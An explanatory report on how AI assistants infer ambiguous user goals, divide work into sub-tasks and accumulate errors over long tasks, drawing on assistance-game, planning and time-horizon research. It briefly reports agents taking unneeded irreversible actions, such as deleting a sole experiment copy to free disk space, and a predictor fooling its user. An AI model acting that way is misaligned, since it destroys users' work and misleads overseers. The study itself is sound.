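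The assistant chose its actions based on its own beliefs about the goal, so they give it no new evidence about the goal. It should multiply by the likelihood of the user's actions only and treat its own actions as fixed inputs. Suppose the assistant starts with a probability of 0.5, opens the ledger folder itself, and counts that as if the manager had done it. The posterior rises to 0.75, then to 0.90 after a second visit and 0.96 after a third, even though the manager has done nothing in the meantime.

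A language-model agent can make a version of this error by mistaking dates it chose for its own first query for dates the manager gave. A builder can reduce the risk by recording who supplied each detail. What the assistant finds by acting is still evidence about the goal, such as four old reports that all cover fiscal quarters, and so is the user's reaction to its work. If the manager reads a draft headed "August to October" and corrects only the title, that is evidence for the fiscal quarter. The manager's silence is not evidence if they haven't opened the draft.

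### Asking, waiting and helping with several goals at once

An assistant that gives a goal a posterior probability of 0.75 still has to decide how to act. *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) combines inference and action in a model called a hidden-goal Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, the probabilities that actions lead from one state to another, and rewards. In the hidden-goal version, the user picks a goal from a finite list at the start and keeps it. The user and the assistant take turns, and the assistant can see everything except the goal. It must choose actions that maximize the user's expected total reward, and it can always choose to do nothing.

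The assistant can help in several ways without being certain of the goal. Fern and Tadepalli (2010), in *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants*, mention asking the user, working toward the most likely goal, and taking actions that serve many goals at once. Which is best depends on the circumstances. Suppose a report on the wrong quarter wastes 60 minutes of work. If the probability that the manager means the fiscal quarter is 0.75, starting on that report wastes 15 minutes on average. If the manager is at the desk and a question takes five minutes, asking is better. If the manager is about to open last quarter's report, and two minutes of watching would reveal the answer, waiting is better still. If the manager is on a flight, the assistant can fetch the figures for July to October, which cover both quarters, and leave the charts until the manager lands. In the maze,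 CLIPS also chose an action that served more than one goal. When a user asked it to open a red door and there were two, it unlocked the one that led to both of the likely gems.

Fern and colleagues prove that finding the best policy is PSPACE-complete even when every action has a certain outcome, so there is almost certainly no efficient method for all cases. The problem is easier when the assistant only offers help that the user can ignore without consequence, such as a shortcut to a folder. A simple policy that does well in this case is to rule out goals inconsistent with the user's actions, then offer whatever most of the remaining probability favours. Each rejected offer removes at least half of the remaining probability, so the expected number of rejections is at most the entropy of the prior in bits, which is less than eight for 226 equally likely folders. The guarantee doesn't cover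 actions such as sending an email, which the user can't ignore without consequence.

In a test with 12 computer science students in a grid of doors, the assistant cut the users' actions by 51% to 55%, depending on the version. Opening doors at random would have saved 25%, and knowing the goal in advance would have saved 78%. In a cooking game with eight recipes, one version of the assistant waited until a single recipe was much more likely than the others and saved 54% of the actions, while a version that acted on less certainty saved 64%. Wrong guesses did little harm in that game because the researchers had barred the assistant from pouring ingredients, which the user couldn't undo. A similar rule would suit the report, with the assistant free to fetch and draft but the email treated separately.

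These assistants never asked questions because of how they choose actions. They estimate how well each action would serve each possible goal, then average those estimates using the posterior over goals. This treats all doubt about the goal as if it would vanish after the next step, so asking a question appears to have no value. CLIPS uses the same approximation. Both groups of researchers say that an assistant would have to look further ahead to account for the benefit of asking.

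Fern and colleagues treat the user's behaviour as fixed, whereas an assistance game treats the user as a second player. Both players receive the same reward, but only the user knows what it depends on, and the assistant has to learn this during play. The user therefore has a reason to reveal the goal, for example by opening the ledger folder while the assistant is watching. Only small games can be solved exactly, so researchers usually fix a model of the user, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues did, which turns the game back into a decision problem with a hidden goal. AssistanceZero, a 2025 algorithm, trains an assistant through simulated play in an assistance game set in Minecraft.

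Reward learning is the main alternative. It first learns what people want from their feedback, such as their choices between pairs of answers, and then trains the system to pursue what it has learned. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, describe it as a special case of the assistance game in which the human acts only to give information. Rohin Shah and colleagues argued in 2020 that an assistant that learns and acts under one policy has an advantage over one that keeps the two stages apart, because it can take account of how its actions affect what it will learn. It can put off a question until the answer matters and do useful work in the meantime. In the report job, a strict two-stage assistant would have to settle which quarter the user meant before it fetched anything, while a single-policy assistant could fetch four months of figures and ask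 when it reached the first chart. However, the single-policy approach is a harder problem to solve and depends more on the model of the user.

### What language models do implicitly

A language model has no list of goals and no prior that a builder can read. It may still do something related. Text written by people depends on what the writers wanted, so a model that predicts text well has to allow for different goals behind the same words. Ideally, its prediction would be a weighted average:

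P(next words | context) = Σ P(*g* | context) × P(next words | context, *g*)

The weights are a posterior over goals, but the output doesn't show them. If the fiscal report has a weight of 0.75, a model that samples words in proportion to their probability would write a calendar report one time in four, and a model that always picks the most likely words would always write a fiscal one. Neither method compares how bad a wrong report would be for the user with how bad a question would be, though later training can teach a model to do so.

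GPT-4V, the only general-purpose language model in the maze experiments, gave the true gem a probability of 0.29, close to chance. This is weak evidence about today's language models, because GPT-4V dates from 2023 and saw only a single image of the final scene, with no examples. The maze also requires spatial planning, which the office job does not. The more recent tests use office-like work but measure goal inference less directly. The agents that Wen and colleagues tested, including one built on GPT-5.4, usually showed no sign of noticing a gap, but an agent that had considered several interpretations internally and written up the most likely one would look the same. When AM-Bench left out the goal, task completion fell sharply among the models tested, which included GPT-5.6. This suggests that context often did not make up for the missing goal, though unanswered questions explain part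 of the fall.

In CLIPS, a language model judges how likely a sentence would be if the user had a certain plan, and the probability of each goal is then calculated separately. A builder could do the same with the report by listing the candidate quarters, having a model score how likely the manager's messages would be under each, and keeping the posterior where the assistant's own program can compare it with a threshold. The scores could still be wrong, but someone could inspect them. The main difficulty is listing the candidates, which is easy for quarters but hard for a request like "make the report better".

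### A missing goal or a wrong model of the user

Bayes' rule divides all the probability among the goals on the list, even if the true goal isn't there. Suppose the manager wants a rolling twelve months, but the assistant considers only the fiscal and calendar quarters. The manager opens a file of annual totals, an action with a likelihood of 0.02 under fiscal and 0.01 under calendar. With equal priors, the posterior for fiscal is 0.67. Neither goal explains the action well, but the posterior reflects only that fiscal explains it twice as well as calendar.

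A partial remedy is to add "something else" as a candidate. If its prior is 0.1, each quarter's is 0.45, and a manager with some other goal would open that file with probability 0.2, then the probability of "something else" after the same click is 0.60. An assistant can't write a report on "something else", but it can treat the result as a reason to ask. The 0.2 is a guess, and setting it too high would make the assistant suspect another goal after every unusual click.

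Fern and colleagues used a similar idea to predict which of 226 folders a user would open. An earlier system considered only folders the user had visited before, along with their parent folders, and needed 1.37 clicks on average over 810 recorded requests. Giving every folder some probability reduced this to 1.32, and also revising the predictions after each click reduced it to 1.23. The clicks were simulated by assuming that the user always took the shortest route, so real users would probably have gained less.

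Their theory also shows why leaving a goal out is much worse than giving it too little weight. If the assistant has the wrong prior, the bound on rejected offers grows by a term that measures how far the assumed prior is from the true one. For example, if two goals are equally likely but the assistant gives one of them a probability of 0.05, the bound rises from 1 rejection to about 2.2. If the assistant gives that goal a probability of zero, the term is infinite and there is no longer a guarantee.

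An assistant with a wrong model of the user will misjudge how likely the user's actions are under each possible goal. *A Model Of Plan Inference That Distinguishes Between The Beliefs of Actors and Observers* criticises the assumption that the observer and the person observed believe the same things about how actions work. For example, a manager may open the ledger folder in the false belief that it holds calendar-quarter figures. An assistant that knows what is in the folder, and assumes the manager does too, will treat the click as evidence for the wrong goal. It will also miss the chance to point out the mistake, which might have been the most useful thing it could do.

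In 2020, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested sequential inverse plan search on players who didn't match its assumptions. In a game of spelling words with blocks, which had five possible goals, the method ranked the true goal first in 87% of cases when the players matched its assumptions, 73% with five real people, and 43% with simulated players who judged their progress much more crudely than it assumed. In the maze, though, accuracy rose from 73% to 90% when the players were better at judging distances than the method assumed, because efficient players' actions reveal their goals more clearly. Part of the fall in the other cases likewise came from the players' behaviour, which was erratic and would be hard for any observer to interpret.

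### Helping without inferring a goal

If goals are hard to list, an assistant might do better to increase the user's empowerment than to infer their goals. Empowerment measures how much a person's actions can influence what happens next, whatever the person wants to achieve. Formally, it is the mutual information between actions and later states, or how much knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the outcome. A user with more empowerment is better able to pursue many goals.

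Ellis and colleagues applied the idea to assistants that suggest code while a person types. Predictable boilerplate involves few real choices, so the assistant should write it and stop where the programmer has a real choice to make. To train the assistant, they took 4,138 programming problems, each with a solution attempt by the language model Gemma-3-27B, and cut each attempt off at a random point. A second model then measured how predictable the continuation was. The assistant learned to write the longest stretch whose total probability stayed above a threshold, and then stop. This method required no human feedback and no statement of what the programmer wanted.

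The trained assistants raised the share of problems solved by an average of 192% over a conventionally trained baseline, in tests on 554 competition problems with a language model playing the programmer. Eighteen people then tried an assistant trained this way and an untrained one limited to short suggestions, without knowing which was which, and 78% said they would rather use the trained one. It made about 208 suggestions per person, compared with 333 from the untrained assistant. People accepted only 8.1% of the trained assistant's suggestions, compared with 6.2% of the other's, and deleted a quarter less of the text they had accepted. The difference in how relevant they found the suggestions could have been due to chance. Both assistants were built on Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024. All the problems came from programming competitions, and Ellis and colleagues leave everyday code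 to future work.

The method also relies more on guessing than its description suggests. The second model implicitly infers the goal, because a continuation is predictable only given what the programmer seems to be writing. How far the assistant goes depends on the threshold, which differed between the two experiments. In the simulation, a training passage ended before its total probability fell below about 80%. In the human study, the researchers let the probability fall to about 6%, after people in a pilot tended to prefer that setting. A fifty-fifty choice would end the passage at the 80% threshold but not at the 6% one. An assistant trained with the lower threshold could easily write "July to September" in the quarterly report and carry on, since a common reading of a word is also a predictable one.

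A larger objection is that people don't always want more options. The manager wants the report finished and sent. Sending the email rules out every other version of it, so an assistant that aimed only to keep the manager's options open would have a reason never to send it. Empowerment suits the drafting better. The assistant would fetch the figures and lay out the pages but leave the choice of quarter to the manager. Empowerment also takes no account of other people. Access to everyone's salary file would greatly increase what the manager could do, but the employees might well object.

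## Splitting the goal into sub-tasks

An assistant that knows what the manager wants still has to divide the work. A correct division meets three conditions. The sub-tasks together achieve the goal, their order respects the dependencies between them, and none of them does more than the goal requires. The report job can be divided into its 20 sub-tasks like this:

| Sub-tasks | Work | Comes after |
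|---|---|---|
| 1 | Settle the period, the source of the figures, the format and the recipients | – |
| 2–7 | Fetch revenue, costs, headcount, the budget, last quarter's results and last year's | 1 |
| 8 | Check the figures against the totals in the closed accounts | 2–7 |
| 9–12 | Calculate growth, profit margin, the gap from the budget and the split by region | 8 |
| 13–15 | Draw three charts | 9–12 |
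| 16–18 | Write the commentary, the summary and the email | 13–15 |
| 19 | Check every number and date in the memo | 16–18 |
| 20 | Send the email | 19 |

The first dependency is loose, since the assistant can fetch four months of figures before it knows the quarter.

A plan fails the first condition if it leaves out the budget figures and the comparison with them, because the manager won't learn whether the team overspent even if the assistant does the other 18 sub-tasks perfectly. A plan that swaps the last two sub-tasks fails the second condition, because the assistant would find a wrong total only after the team had received it. Drawing the charts before checking the figures is a milder mistake of the same kind, since the assistant can redraw them. A plan fails the third condition if it adds a sub-task such as "correct the ledger where its totals look wrong". This might improve the memo,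 but the manager asked for a report, not for changes to the accounts.

Checks of the finished work often miss failures of the third kind. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined 2,518 agent runs in programming, computer use and bioinformatics. They found 65 unsafe actions, none of which was necessary for the task and 75% of which were irreversible. In one run, an agent that had run out of disk space deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The run still counted as a success. A builder can be relaxed about extra sub-tasks that only read data, such as fetching a fourth month, and strict about those that change or delete something.

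All three conditions assume that the assistant has understood the goal. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) therefore counts misunderstanding the user's goal and leaving out required sub-tasks as separate errors.

### Predicting how the user would divide the work

An assistant could split a goal into sub-tasks by predicting which commands the user would have given instead of the original one. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed this in *Automated assistants*, a post on his AI control blog that predates agents built on language models.

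If the user's command is primitive, such as "Send message M", the assistant performs it. Otherwise a predictor, trained on the user's demonstrations, predicts the commands that the user would have entered to carry it out. The assistant then handles each of these commands in the same way until only primitive commands remain. For the report, the predicted commands might include "Fetch the revenue for August to October from the closed accounts". That command isn't primitive, so the predictor splits it into "Open the accounts", "Select the three months" and "Export the revenue column".

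For about 1% of commands, the assistant first asks the user for a demonstration. Half of these demonstrations are of the command just given, and half are of a command that the predictor expects to come up while the user works out a demonstration. The second kind matters because the manager never directly says "Select the three months", but the assistant carries out many such commands. A manager who gave 100 commands a week would give about one demonstration, while the assistant might make thousands of small decisions.

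The demonstrations keep the assistant tied to the user's judgment because they can cover any level of the work, and because the correct division is by definition the one the user would have given. Christiano calls this keeping the user "in the counterfactual loop". However, the requests for demonstrations come at random rather than when the predictor is unsure. If the predictor gives the fiscal quarter a probability of 0.75, the assistant will usually act on that guess without asking. A builder could add requests for doubtful cases, but would have to keep them separate from the random ones, which show how well the predictor does on ordinary commands.

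The predictor has to be very good. Even for "Which direction is home?", it has to combine a location with a compass reading. To predict how a user would design a machine, it would have to plan and use resources like an agent, which raises the problems of control that the scheme is meant to avoid. Christiano suggests two ways to manage with a weaker predictor:

- It can learn the user's next step instead of the whole list. To find out whether it will rain, it learns to look up the location, then to query a weather site for those coordinates, then to display the answer. Each step is easy to predict from what the user has just seen.
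- The assistant can treat "Predict how the user would do this" as a command in its own right and divide that into steps too. It can then draw on similar past cases or on what it knows about the user's aims.

One objection is that the user must be able to judge every decision the assistant makes, even when it relies on methods the user doesn't know. Christiano replies that users need to understand a decision only when they are asked about it, and that they can then read documentation and get help from the assistant. It is unclear how much this would limit the assistant, and the post reports no experiments.

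How to train the predictor is also unsettled. A weak predictor trained to imitate the user may make a guess that is reasonable as a prediction but bad as an action. A strong predictor trained to produce answers the user rates highly may find ones that fool the user. Christiano did not know how to get the benefits of both methods.

Even if the assistant predicts perfectly, it will only divide the goal the way the manager would. This should help with the third condition, since few managers would rewrite the ledger to finish a memo. It helps less with the first, because a manager who tends to forget the budget comparison will get reports without one.

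### Bad sub-plans and bad actions

An assistant can divide a task well and still fail to complete it. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of planning error. In a sub-plan error, the agent understands the objective but divides it into steps that are wrong, incomplete, badly ordered or inefficient. For example, an agent moving a database might delete the backup before the data has finished copying. In an action error, the plan is sound but the agent carries out a step incorrectly, for instance by mistyping a command.

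In the report job, a query that accidentally leaves out 31 October is an action error, and rerunning it with the right dates fixes the error. If the plan itself omits the budget, repeating its steps won't fix the problem.

To study such failures, the researchers built tasks on websites, at an operating system's command line, in databases, and with a simulated pair of robot arms. They started with short tasks they had checked were solvable, then lengthened them by inserting necessary steps or joining several tasks together. GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, both from 2025, failed in 1,995 of 3,132 runs. A language model sorted the failures into seven categories: planning errors, misunderstood instructions, false assumptions, problems with the environment, forgotten constraints, limited memory, and the build-up of earlier errors. On a sample of 40 failures, its labels agreed well with a person's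 (a kappa of 0.84, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

Planning errors were the largest category for both models, at 64.9% of GPT-5-mini's failures and 46.5% of Claude's. The share varied much more between settings:

| Setting | Failed runs | Share due to planning errors |
|---|---|---|
| Robot arms | 78 | 94.9% |
| Databases | 53 | 79.3% |
| Websites | 582 | 74.9% |
| Command line | 1,282 | 36.7% |

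The figure for robot arms mostly reflects the experiment's design. The agent had to write its whole plan in advance and a simulator executed it, so little else could go wrong. At the command line, misunderstood instructions caused another 25.9% of failures, which better planning would not have prevented. The totals are also approximate. Weighted by the number of failures, the shares for the two models imply that planning errors caused about 57% of all failures, but the shares for the four settings imply 51%. Because Wang, Bai and colleagues report sub-plan and action errors as one category, neither figure shows how often the division into sub-tasks was at fault.

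Rahman and colleagues did separate the two, using a wider range of mostly newer models from the Claude, GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi families. Of the 6,967 mistakes they classified, 45.1% were faulty actions and 24.0% were planning faults. But about two-thirds of the faulty actions followed from something that had already gone wrong. In 46% of the runs that went wrong, the first mistake was in reasoning or planning. The most common single mistake was a strategy that could not have solved the task however well the agent carried it out. A builder who counted only rejected commands would therefore often be fixing the effects of earlier problems.

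### Choosing the next step and looking ahead

An assistant can make a bad plan by choosing whichever step looks best at the moment. Suppose it can open the sales system immediately but needs a login for the closed accounts. It might fetch revenue from the sales system because that seems faster, then find in sub-task 8 that the totals don't match.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, tested this in a setting where agents had all the information they needed. The agents answered questions by following links through a knowledge graph, a network of facts about people, places and things. Each question came with a part of the graph that was certain to contain a path to the answer. The researchers compared four ways of choosing a link:

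- Step-by-step choice takes the link with the best immediate score.
- Beam search keeps the eight partial paths with the best total scores so far.
- Look-ahead simulates two steps from each option before choosing.
- FLARE, the researchers' own method, simulates up to three steps many times, has a language model score whole paths, and uses those scores to revise its rating of the first link. It then takes one step and plans again.

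They also identified "traps", first steps that score well immediately but make the answer unreachable or much further away. The results below are averages over three sets of questions.

| Method | Fell into a trap at the first step | Average step of the first error | Reached the answer after an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step choice | 55.6% | 1.6 | 5.4% |
| Beam search | 71.9% | 2.0 | 11.4% |
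| Look-ahead | 23.6% | 2.8 | 22.4% |
| FLARE | 17.8% | 3.2 | 29.7% |

Beam search fell into more traps than step-by-step choice because it considers more paths but still ranks them by immediate scores. The best evidence that the first step matters comes from experiments in which the researchers chose it for the agent. All the methods they compared did about equally well after a correct first step, and all of them failed after a trap.

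On ComplexWebQuestions, the hardest of the three sets, average accuracy was 59.8% for step-by-step choice, 66.5% for look-ahead and 71.8% for FLARE. These averages cover four models from 2024 (two sizes of Llama 3.1, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o). Questions in that set typically take only two to four links, so "long-horizon" here means a much shorter task than the report job.

Looking a few steps ahead helps only if the consequences appear within those steps. Wang, Wu and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, an agent that looks *k* steps ahead in a task of *H* steps loses at least

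*R* × ⌊(*H* − 1)/(*k* + 1)⌋

compared with the best plan, where *R* is the largest reward for a single step and the brackets mean rounding down. With 20 steps and a look-ahead of two, the loss is 6*R*. An assistant choosing its data source at sub-task 2 would have to look six sub-tasks ahead to reach the failed check.

The paper's broader claim, that step-by-step reasoning is not planning, is less convincing for current models. The claim treats reasoning as picking the option with the best immediate score, but a model that thinks at length before acting can also consider consequences. The paper's own results suggest this. In ALFWorld, a simulated household where agents find and use objects through text commands, an agent trained by reinforcement learning to think before acting succeeded in 77.4% of tasks, compared with 77.8% for an agent that used FLARE. FLARE also needs a way to simulate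 what each action would do, which is easy in a graph but hard when the next action is to query an unfamiliar database.

### Planning everything first or replanning along the way

The assistant can write out all the sub-tasks before it starts, or revise the rest of the plan as results arrive. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, notes that a full plan works well when the environment is predictable enough for the plan to stay valid.

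In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches on newer but fairly small models, using ALFWorld and SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. The table gives the share of tasks solved.

| Model | ALFWorld, fixed plan | ALFWorld, replanning | SWE-bench, fixed plan | SWE-bench, replanning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 55.6% | 63.3% | 37.2% | 39.5% |
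| Qwen3.6-35B | 55.0% | 66.2% | 30.3% | 23.9% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 51.5% | 55.0% | 24.7% | 17.0% |

In ALFWorld, replanning did better than a fixed plan for all three models, perhaps because an agent that has to search a house for a lamp can't know its later steps in advance. On software bugs, the fixed plan did better for two of the three. A third approach, in which one part of the system divided the task into subgoals and passed them to separate workers, beat both in all six comparisons. Wang, Wu and colleagues also found that replanning did better in ALFWorld, with a success rate of 77.8% against 73.5% for an agent that searched ahead but then committed to a whole plan. With 200 tasks, that difference could easily be due to chance.

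Replanning can introduce errors when the new plan rests on a faulty observation. For example, if a query with a mistyped date returns an empty table, the assistant might conclude that there were no sales in August and rebuild the report around that conclusion.

The two approaches also let the manager step in at different points. With a full plan, the manager can see "July to September" and correct it before the assistant fetches anything. If the assistant replans as it works, the manager can react to real results, such as a chart that stops in September, but the plan may change after the manager has checked it.

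A corrected plan helps only if the assistant follows it. When Oota and colleagues gave agents their own plans as text and let them work in an ordinary loop, the agents carried out every checkable step in order in only 12% to 45% of runs on three of the four benchmarks. In ALFWorld, the rate was 37% to 50% for plans of four or five steps and close to zero for plans of more than seven. These numbers are uncertain because two people who checked a sample of runs often disagreed about whether the agent had followed its plan. Deviating from a plan can also be sensible if a step turns out to be unnecessary. Still, a manager who relies on sub-task 19 to catch mistakes should want the harness to block the email until the assistant has completed that sub-task.

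The manager may also be unable to tell a good plan from a bad one by reading it. In ALFWorld, a language model's ratings of the plans barely correlated with whether the agents succeeded (0.18 at most). People might judge plans better, but the manager's time is probably better spent confirming details that only the manager can confirm, such as the months and the recipients, than deciding whether the charts should come before the commentary.

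*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a "task contract" that would suit this division of labour. The contract is written before work begins and records the outcome, what is out of scope, the evidence needed, and the limits on what the agent may do. The agent can then change its plan without changing the standard for success. For the report, the contract might specify August to October, the closed accounts, a two-page memo, six recipients and no changes to the ledger. The assistant could reorder its charts or find a missing figure another way without consulting the manager, but it would have to ask before changing the months.

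## How errors accumulate as the number of sub-tasks grows

If an assistant divides a report into 20 sub-tasks and does each one correctly 99% of the time, it will get the whole report right only 82% of the time, because one wrong sub-task makes the report wrong. The per-sub-task success rate, *p*, is the probability that the assistant does a sub-task correctly, given that it did the earlier ones correctly. If *p* is the same for all *n* sub-tasks, the probability of getting them all right is *p*ⁿ, which in this example is 0.99²⁰, or about 0.82.

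The same formula gives the longest job that an assistant can do at a required success rate *s*:

*n* = ln *s* / ln *p*

With *p* = 0.99 and *s* = 0.5, this comes to 68.97, so the chance of success falls below one half at 69 sub-tasks. A manager who wants a 90% chance of success can give this assistant at most ten sub-tasks. To get the 20-part report right 99% of the time, the assistant can make only about one error in 2,000 sub-tasks. When errors are rare, making them ten times rarer allows jobs about ten times as long. For example, at *p* = 0.999, the chance of success falls below one half at 693 sub-tasks.

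This simple baseline assumes that every sub-task is necessary, that the risk of error is constant, and that the assistant cannot repair mistakes. It also assumes that the assistant is working toward the right goal.

### A misread goal spoils every sub-task at once

If *r* is again the probability that the assistant misreads the request, it succeeds with probability (1 − *r*) × *p*ⁿ. In the earlier example, the fiscal reading had a probability of 0.75 after the manager opened the ledger folder. An assistant that acts on that reading without asking has *r* = 0.25, so its chance of producing the right report is 0.75 × 0.82, or 61%.

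A builder could improve this by making the assistant more accurate or by having it ask the manager to clarify the goal. The table compares the two options, assuming the manager's answer removes all doubt about the goal.

| | 20 sub-tasks | 200 sub-tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No improvement | 61% | 10% |
| One tenth as many errors per sub-task | 74% | 61% |
| Goal settled | 82% | 13% |
| Both | 98% | 82% |

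For the report, one answer from the manager helps more than a tenfold reduction in errors. For a job of 200 sub-tasks, reducing errors helps more, because an assistant with the right goal will still almost certainly make a mistake somewhere. The two improvements help about equally at 32 sub-tasks. A 25% risk of misreading the goal therefore matters a great deal in an hour's work but is a minor part of the problem in ten hours' work, unless the assistant is already very accurate.

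Misread goals also make the average pass rate for sub-tasks a misleading guide to how many jobs succeed. Suppose an assistant reads the goal correctly in 75% of jobs and then gets each of the 20 sub-tasks right 99% of the time, while a wrong reading spoils all 20. If a builder checks the sub-tasks of many jobs against what each manager wanted, about 74% will pass (0.75 × 0.99 = 0.7425). Raising 0.7425 to the 20th power suggests that only 0.3% of jobs succeed, but 61% do. The formula fails because it treats sub-task failures as independent, when most of them occur together in the quarter of jobs where the goal was misread.

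### Several silent assumptions

Suppose the assistant has to guess five things: the quarter, the source of the figures, the format, the recipients and whether to include the budget comparison. Each guess has a 0.9 chance of being right. If the guesses are independent, the chance that all five are right is 0.9⁵, or 59%. If the assistant must also complete 20 sub-tasks, each with a 0.99 chance of success, the manager has a 48% chance of getting the report they wanted, even though each guess seemed reasonable on its own.

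The guesses may not be independent. An assistant that copies all five details from last quarter's memo will be right about all of them if the manager wants the same thing again. If each guess is 90% likely to be right, the chance that all five are right is 90% when they are always right or wrong together, and 50% when no two are ever wrong in the same job. Taking details from one good precedent is therefore safer than assembling them from several sources, although an outdated precedent can make all of them wrong at once.

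Some wrong guesses are more serious than others. A memo in the wrong format may take ten minutes to fix, while a memo about the wrong months needs new figures, charts and commentary. Multiplying the probabilities shows how often something will be wrong, but not how much it will matter to the manager.

### How long a task current agents can complete

The 0.99 in these examples is illustrative. The best-known measurements of real agents come from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and use time instead of a count of sub-tasks. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR estimates how long a human expert needs for each task, then fits a curve for each agent that predicts its success from that time. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success. It measures difficulty in human time, and the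 agent may finish much faster.

In March 2025, the longest 50% horizon was about an hour. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimated that the best public models had horizons of up to 27 hours in November 2026, on new and harder tasks with checkable answers. They also found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The report job takes an hour, so its length alone should no longer be a serious obstacle for these models.

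Most of METR's tasks involve software, and progress on them may not carry over to work that requires more judgment. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

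Time horizons appear much shorter in companies' own work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's results with data that OpenAI and Google published about their internal AI use. For leading models on 1 September 2026, the extrapolation gave a time horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which puts the internal horizons at about 12 and 9 minutes. When Naam matched the models more closely, the ratios were 33 and 41. These ratios are rough because the extrapolation relies on an index of other benchmarks, but the index alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

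Misread goals could account for part of the gap. A benchmark task with a checkable answer has to specify what counts as success, but a colleague's request often does not. If a company counts an accurate answer to the wrong question as a failure, the horizon it measures internally will be shorter than the benchmark horizon, even if the agent is equally accurate in both settings. The available figures do not show how many of the internal failures had this cause.

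### Half-lives

A time horizon gives the success rate at one task length, and predicting it at other lengths requires a theory of how errors accumulate. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed the simplest theory, in which the hazard rate is constant. The hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next unit of work, given no failure so far. If it is constant, the success rate falls by the same fraction every hour, as in radioactive decay. Success on a task of length *t* is then 2^(−*t*/*T*), where *T* is the 50% horizon, which Ord calls the agent's half-life.

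This is the *p*ⁿ formula in continuous form. With 3-minute sub-tasks and *p* = 0.99, the half-life is about 207 minutes. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent that completes a one-day task 50% of the time will complete a two-day task 25% of the time.

Ord tested the idea on data from 170 METR tasks. A constant hazard rate implies that the 80% horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in that data, the measured 80% horizon was 15 minutes and the 50% horizon was 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered this close enough given the noise. He also found that the exponential curve fitted about as well as METR's own curve, with one adjustable number instead of two. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many sub-tasks, that failing any one fails the task, and that agents are poor at recovering from mistakes.

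People did better on long tasks than a constant hazard rate predicts. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. A constant hazard rate would then imply a 6% success rate at twelve hours, but the measured success rate was above 20%. They may have been better at repairing earlier mistakes. Ord also pointed out that the data pooled people of different ability, which would produce the same pattern even if each person had a constant hazard rate.

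In early 2026, Gus Hamilton fitted a Weibull distribution to METR's data. This adds a shape parameter, *k*, to Ord's half-life model, so that the probability of success is 2^(−(*t*/*T*)ᵏ). When *k* = 1, the two models are the same. The hazard rate falls as the task goes on if *k* is below 1 and rises if *k* is above 1. Hamilton's estimates of *k* were below 1 for every AI model. Ord accepted the correction in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) and put *k* at about 0.6 for most agents and 0.37 for people.

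The choice of curve matters most for short tasks and high standards. Here are the predictions for an agent with a 50% horizon of 27 hours, using the older value of *k* because there is no published fit for the newest models:

| | Constant hazard rate | Weibull, *k* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on a one-hour task | 97% | 91% |
| Success on a 54-hour task | 25% | 35% |
| Longest task with 80% success | 8.7 hours | 4.1 hours |
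| Longest task with 99% success | 23 minutes | 84 seconds |

The two curves agree at 27 hours, but the second predicts almost four times as many failures on an hour-long report. METR's own curve gives a third set of predictions. Ord notes that it fits slightly better than the Weibull, which puts the 99% horizon at a twentieth of the length, and that the data don't show which is right. A builder who needs 99% reliability should therefore measure it on the actual job rather than calculate it from a published 50% horizon.

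### A mixture of easy and hard tasks

The curves don't show that an agent becomes safer as a job goes on, because the hazard rate across all jobs can fall even when the risk within each job stays the same. Suppose that in half of all jobs the assistant does each sub-task correctly with probability 0.99, and in the other half, where the accounts are in a mess, with probability 0.80. Across all the jobs, the risk of failure is 10.5% in the first sub-task, 3.0% in the eleventh and 1.3% in the twenty-first. The risk falls because most of the hard jobs have failed by then and nearly all of the surviving jobs are easy, not because the assistant has become more careful.

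Misread goals have the same effect. If a quarter of jobs fail in the first sub-task because the assistant misread the goal, and it otherwise makes errors 1% of the time, the pooled risk drops from 26% in the first sub-task to 1% in the second. A builder looking only at the pooled numbers might conclude that the assistant becomes more reliable after the first sub-task, when the real problem is that it misread some requests.

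Ord raised the possibility of such a mixture in a 2025 footnote, and Zhao worked out its consequences in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (November 2026). If differences in difficulty multiply each task's hazard rate by its own constant, a Weibull curve with *k* = 0.6 shows only that *k* within a task is at least 0.6. It could be 0.8, 1 or 2, so the hazard rate within a task could be falling, constant or rising. Measuring the curve more precisely would not distinguish these possibilities, because all three produce exactly the same curve.

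Running each task more than once gives some of the missing information. If the hazard rate within tasks is constant, two runs of a one-hour task will both succeed as often as one run of an equally difficult two-hour task. If the risk rises during a task, the two short runs will both succeed more often than the single long one, because failure is more likely in the second hour than in the first. More generally, two runs of length *t* both succeed as often as one run of length 2^(1/*k*) × *t*. This relationship holds even when tasks vary in difficulty, because both runs of a task are equally difficult. A builder can therefore estimate *k* from how often repeated runs agree.

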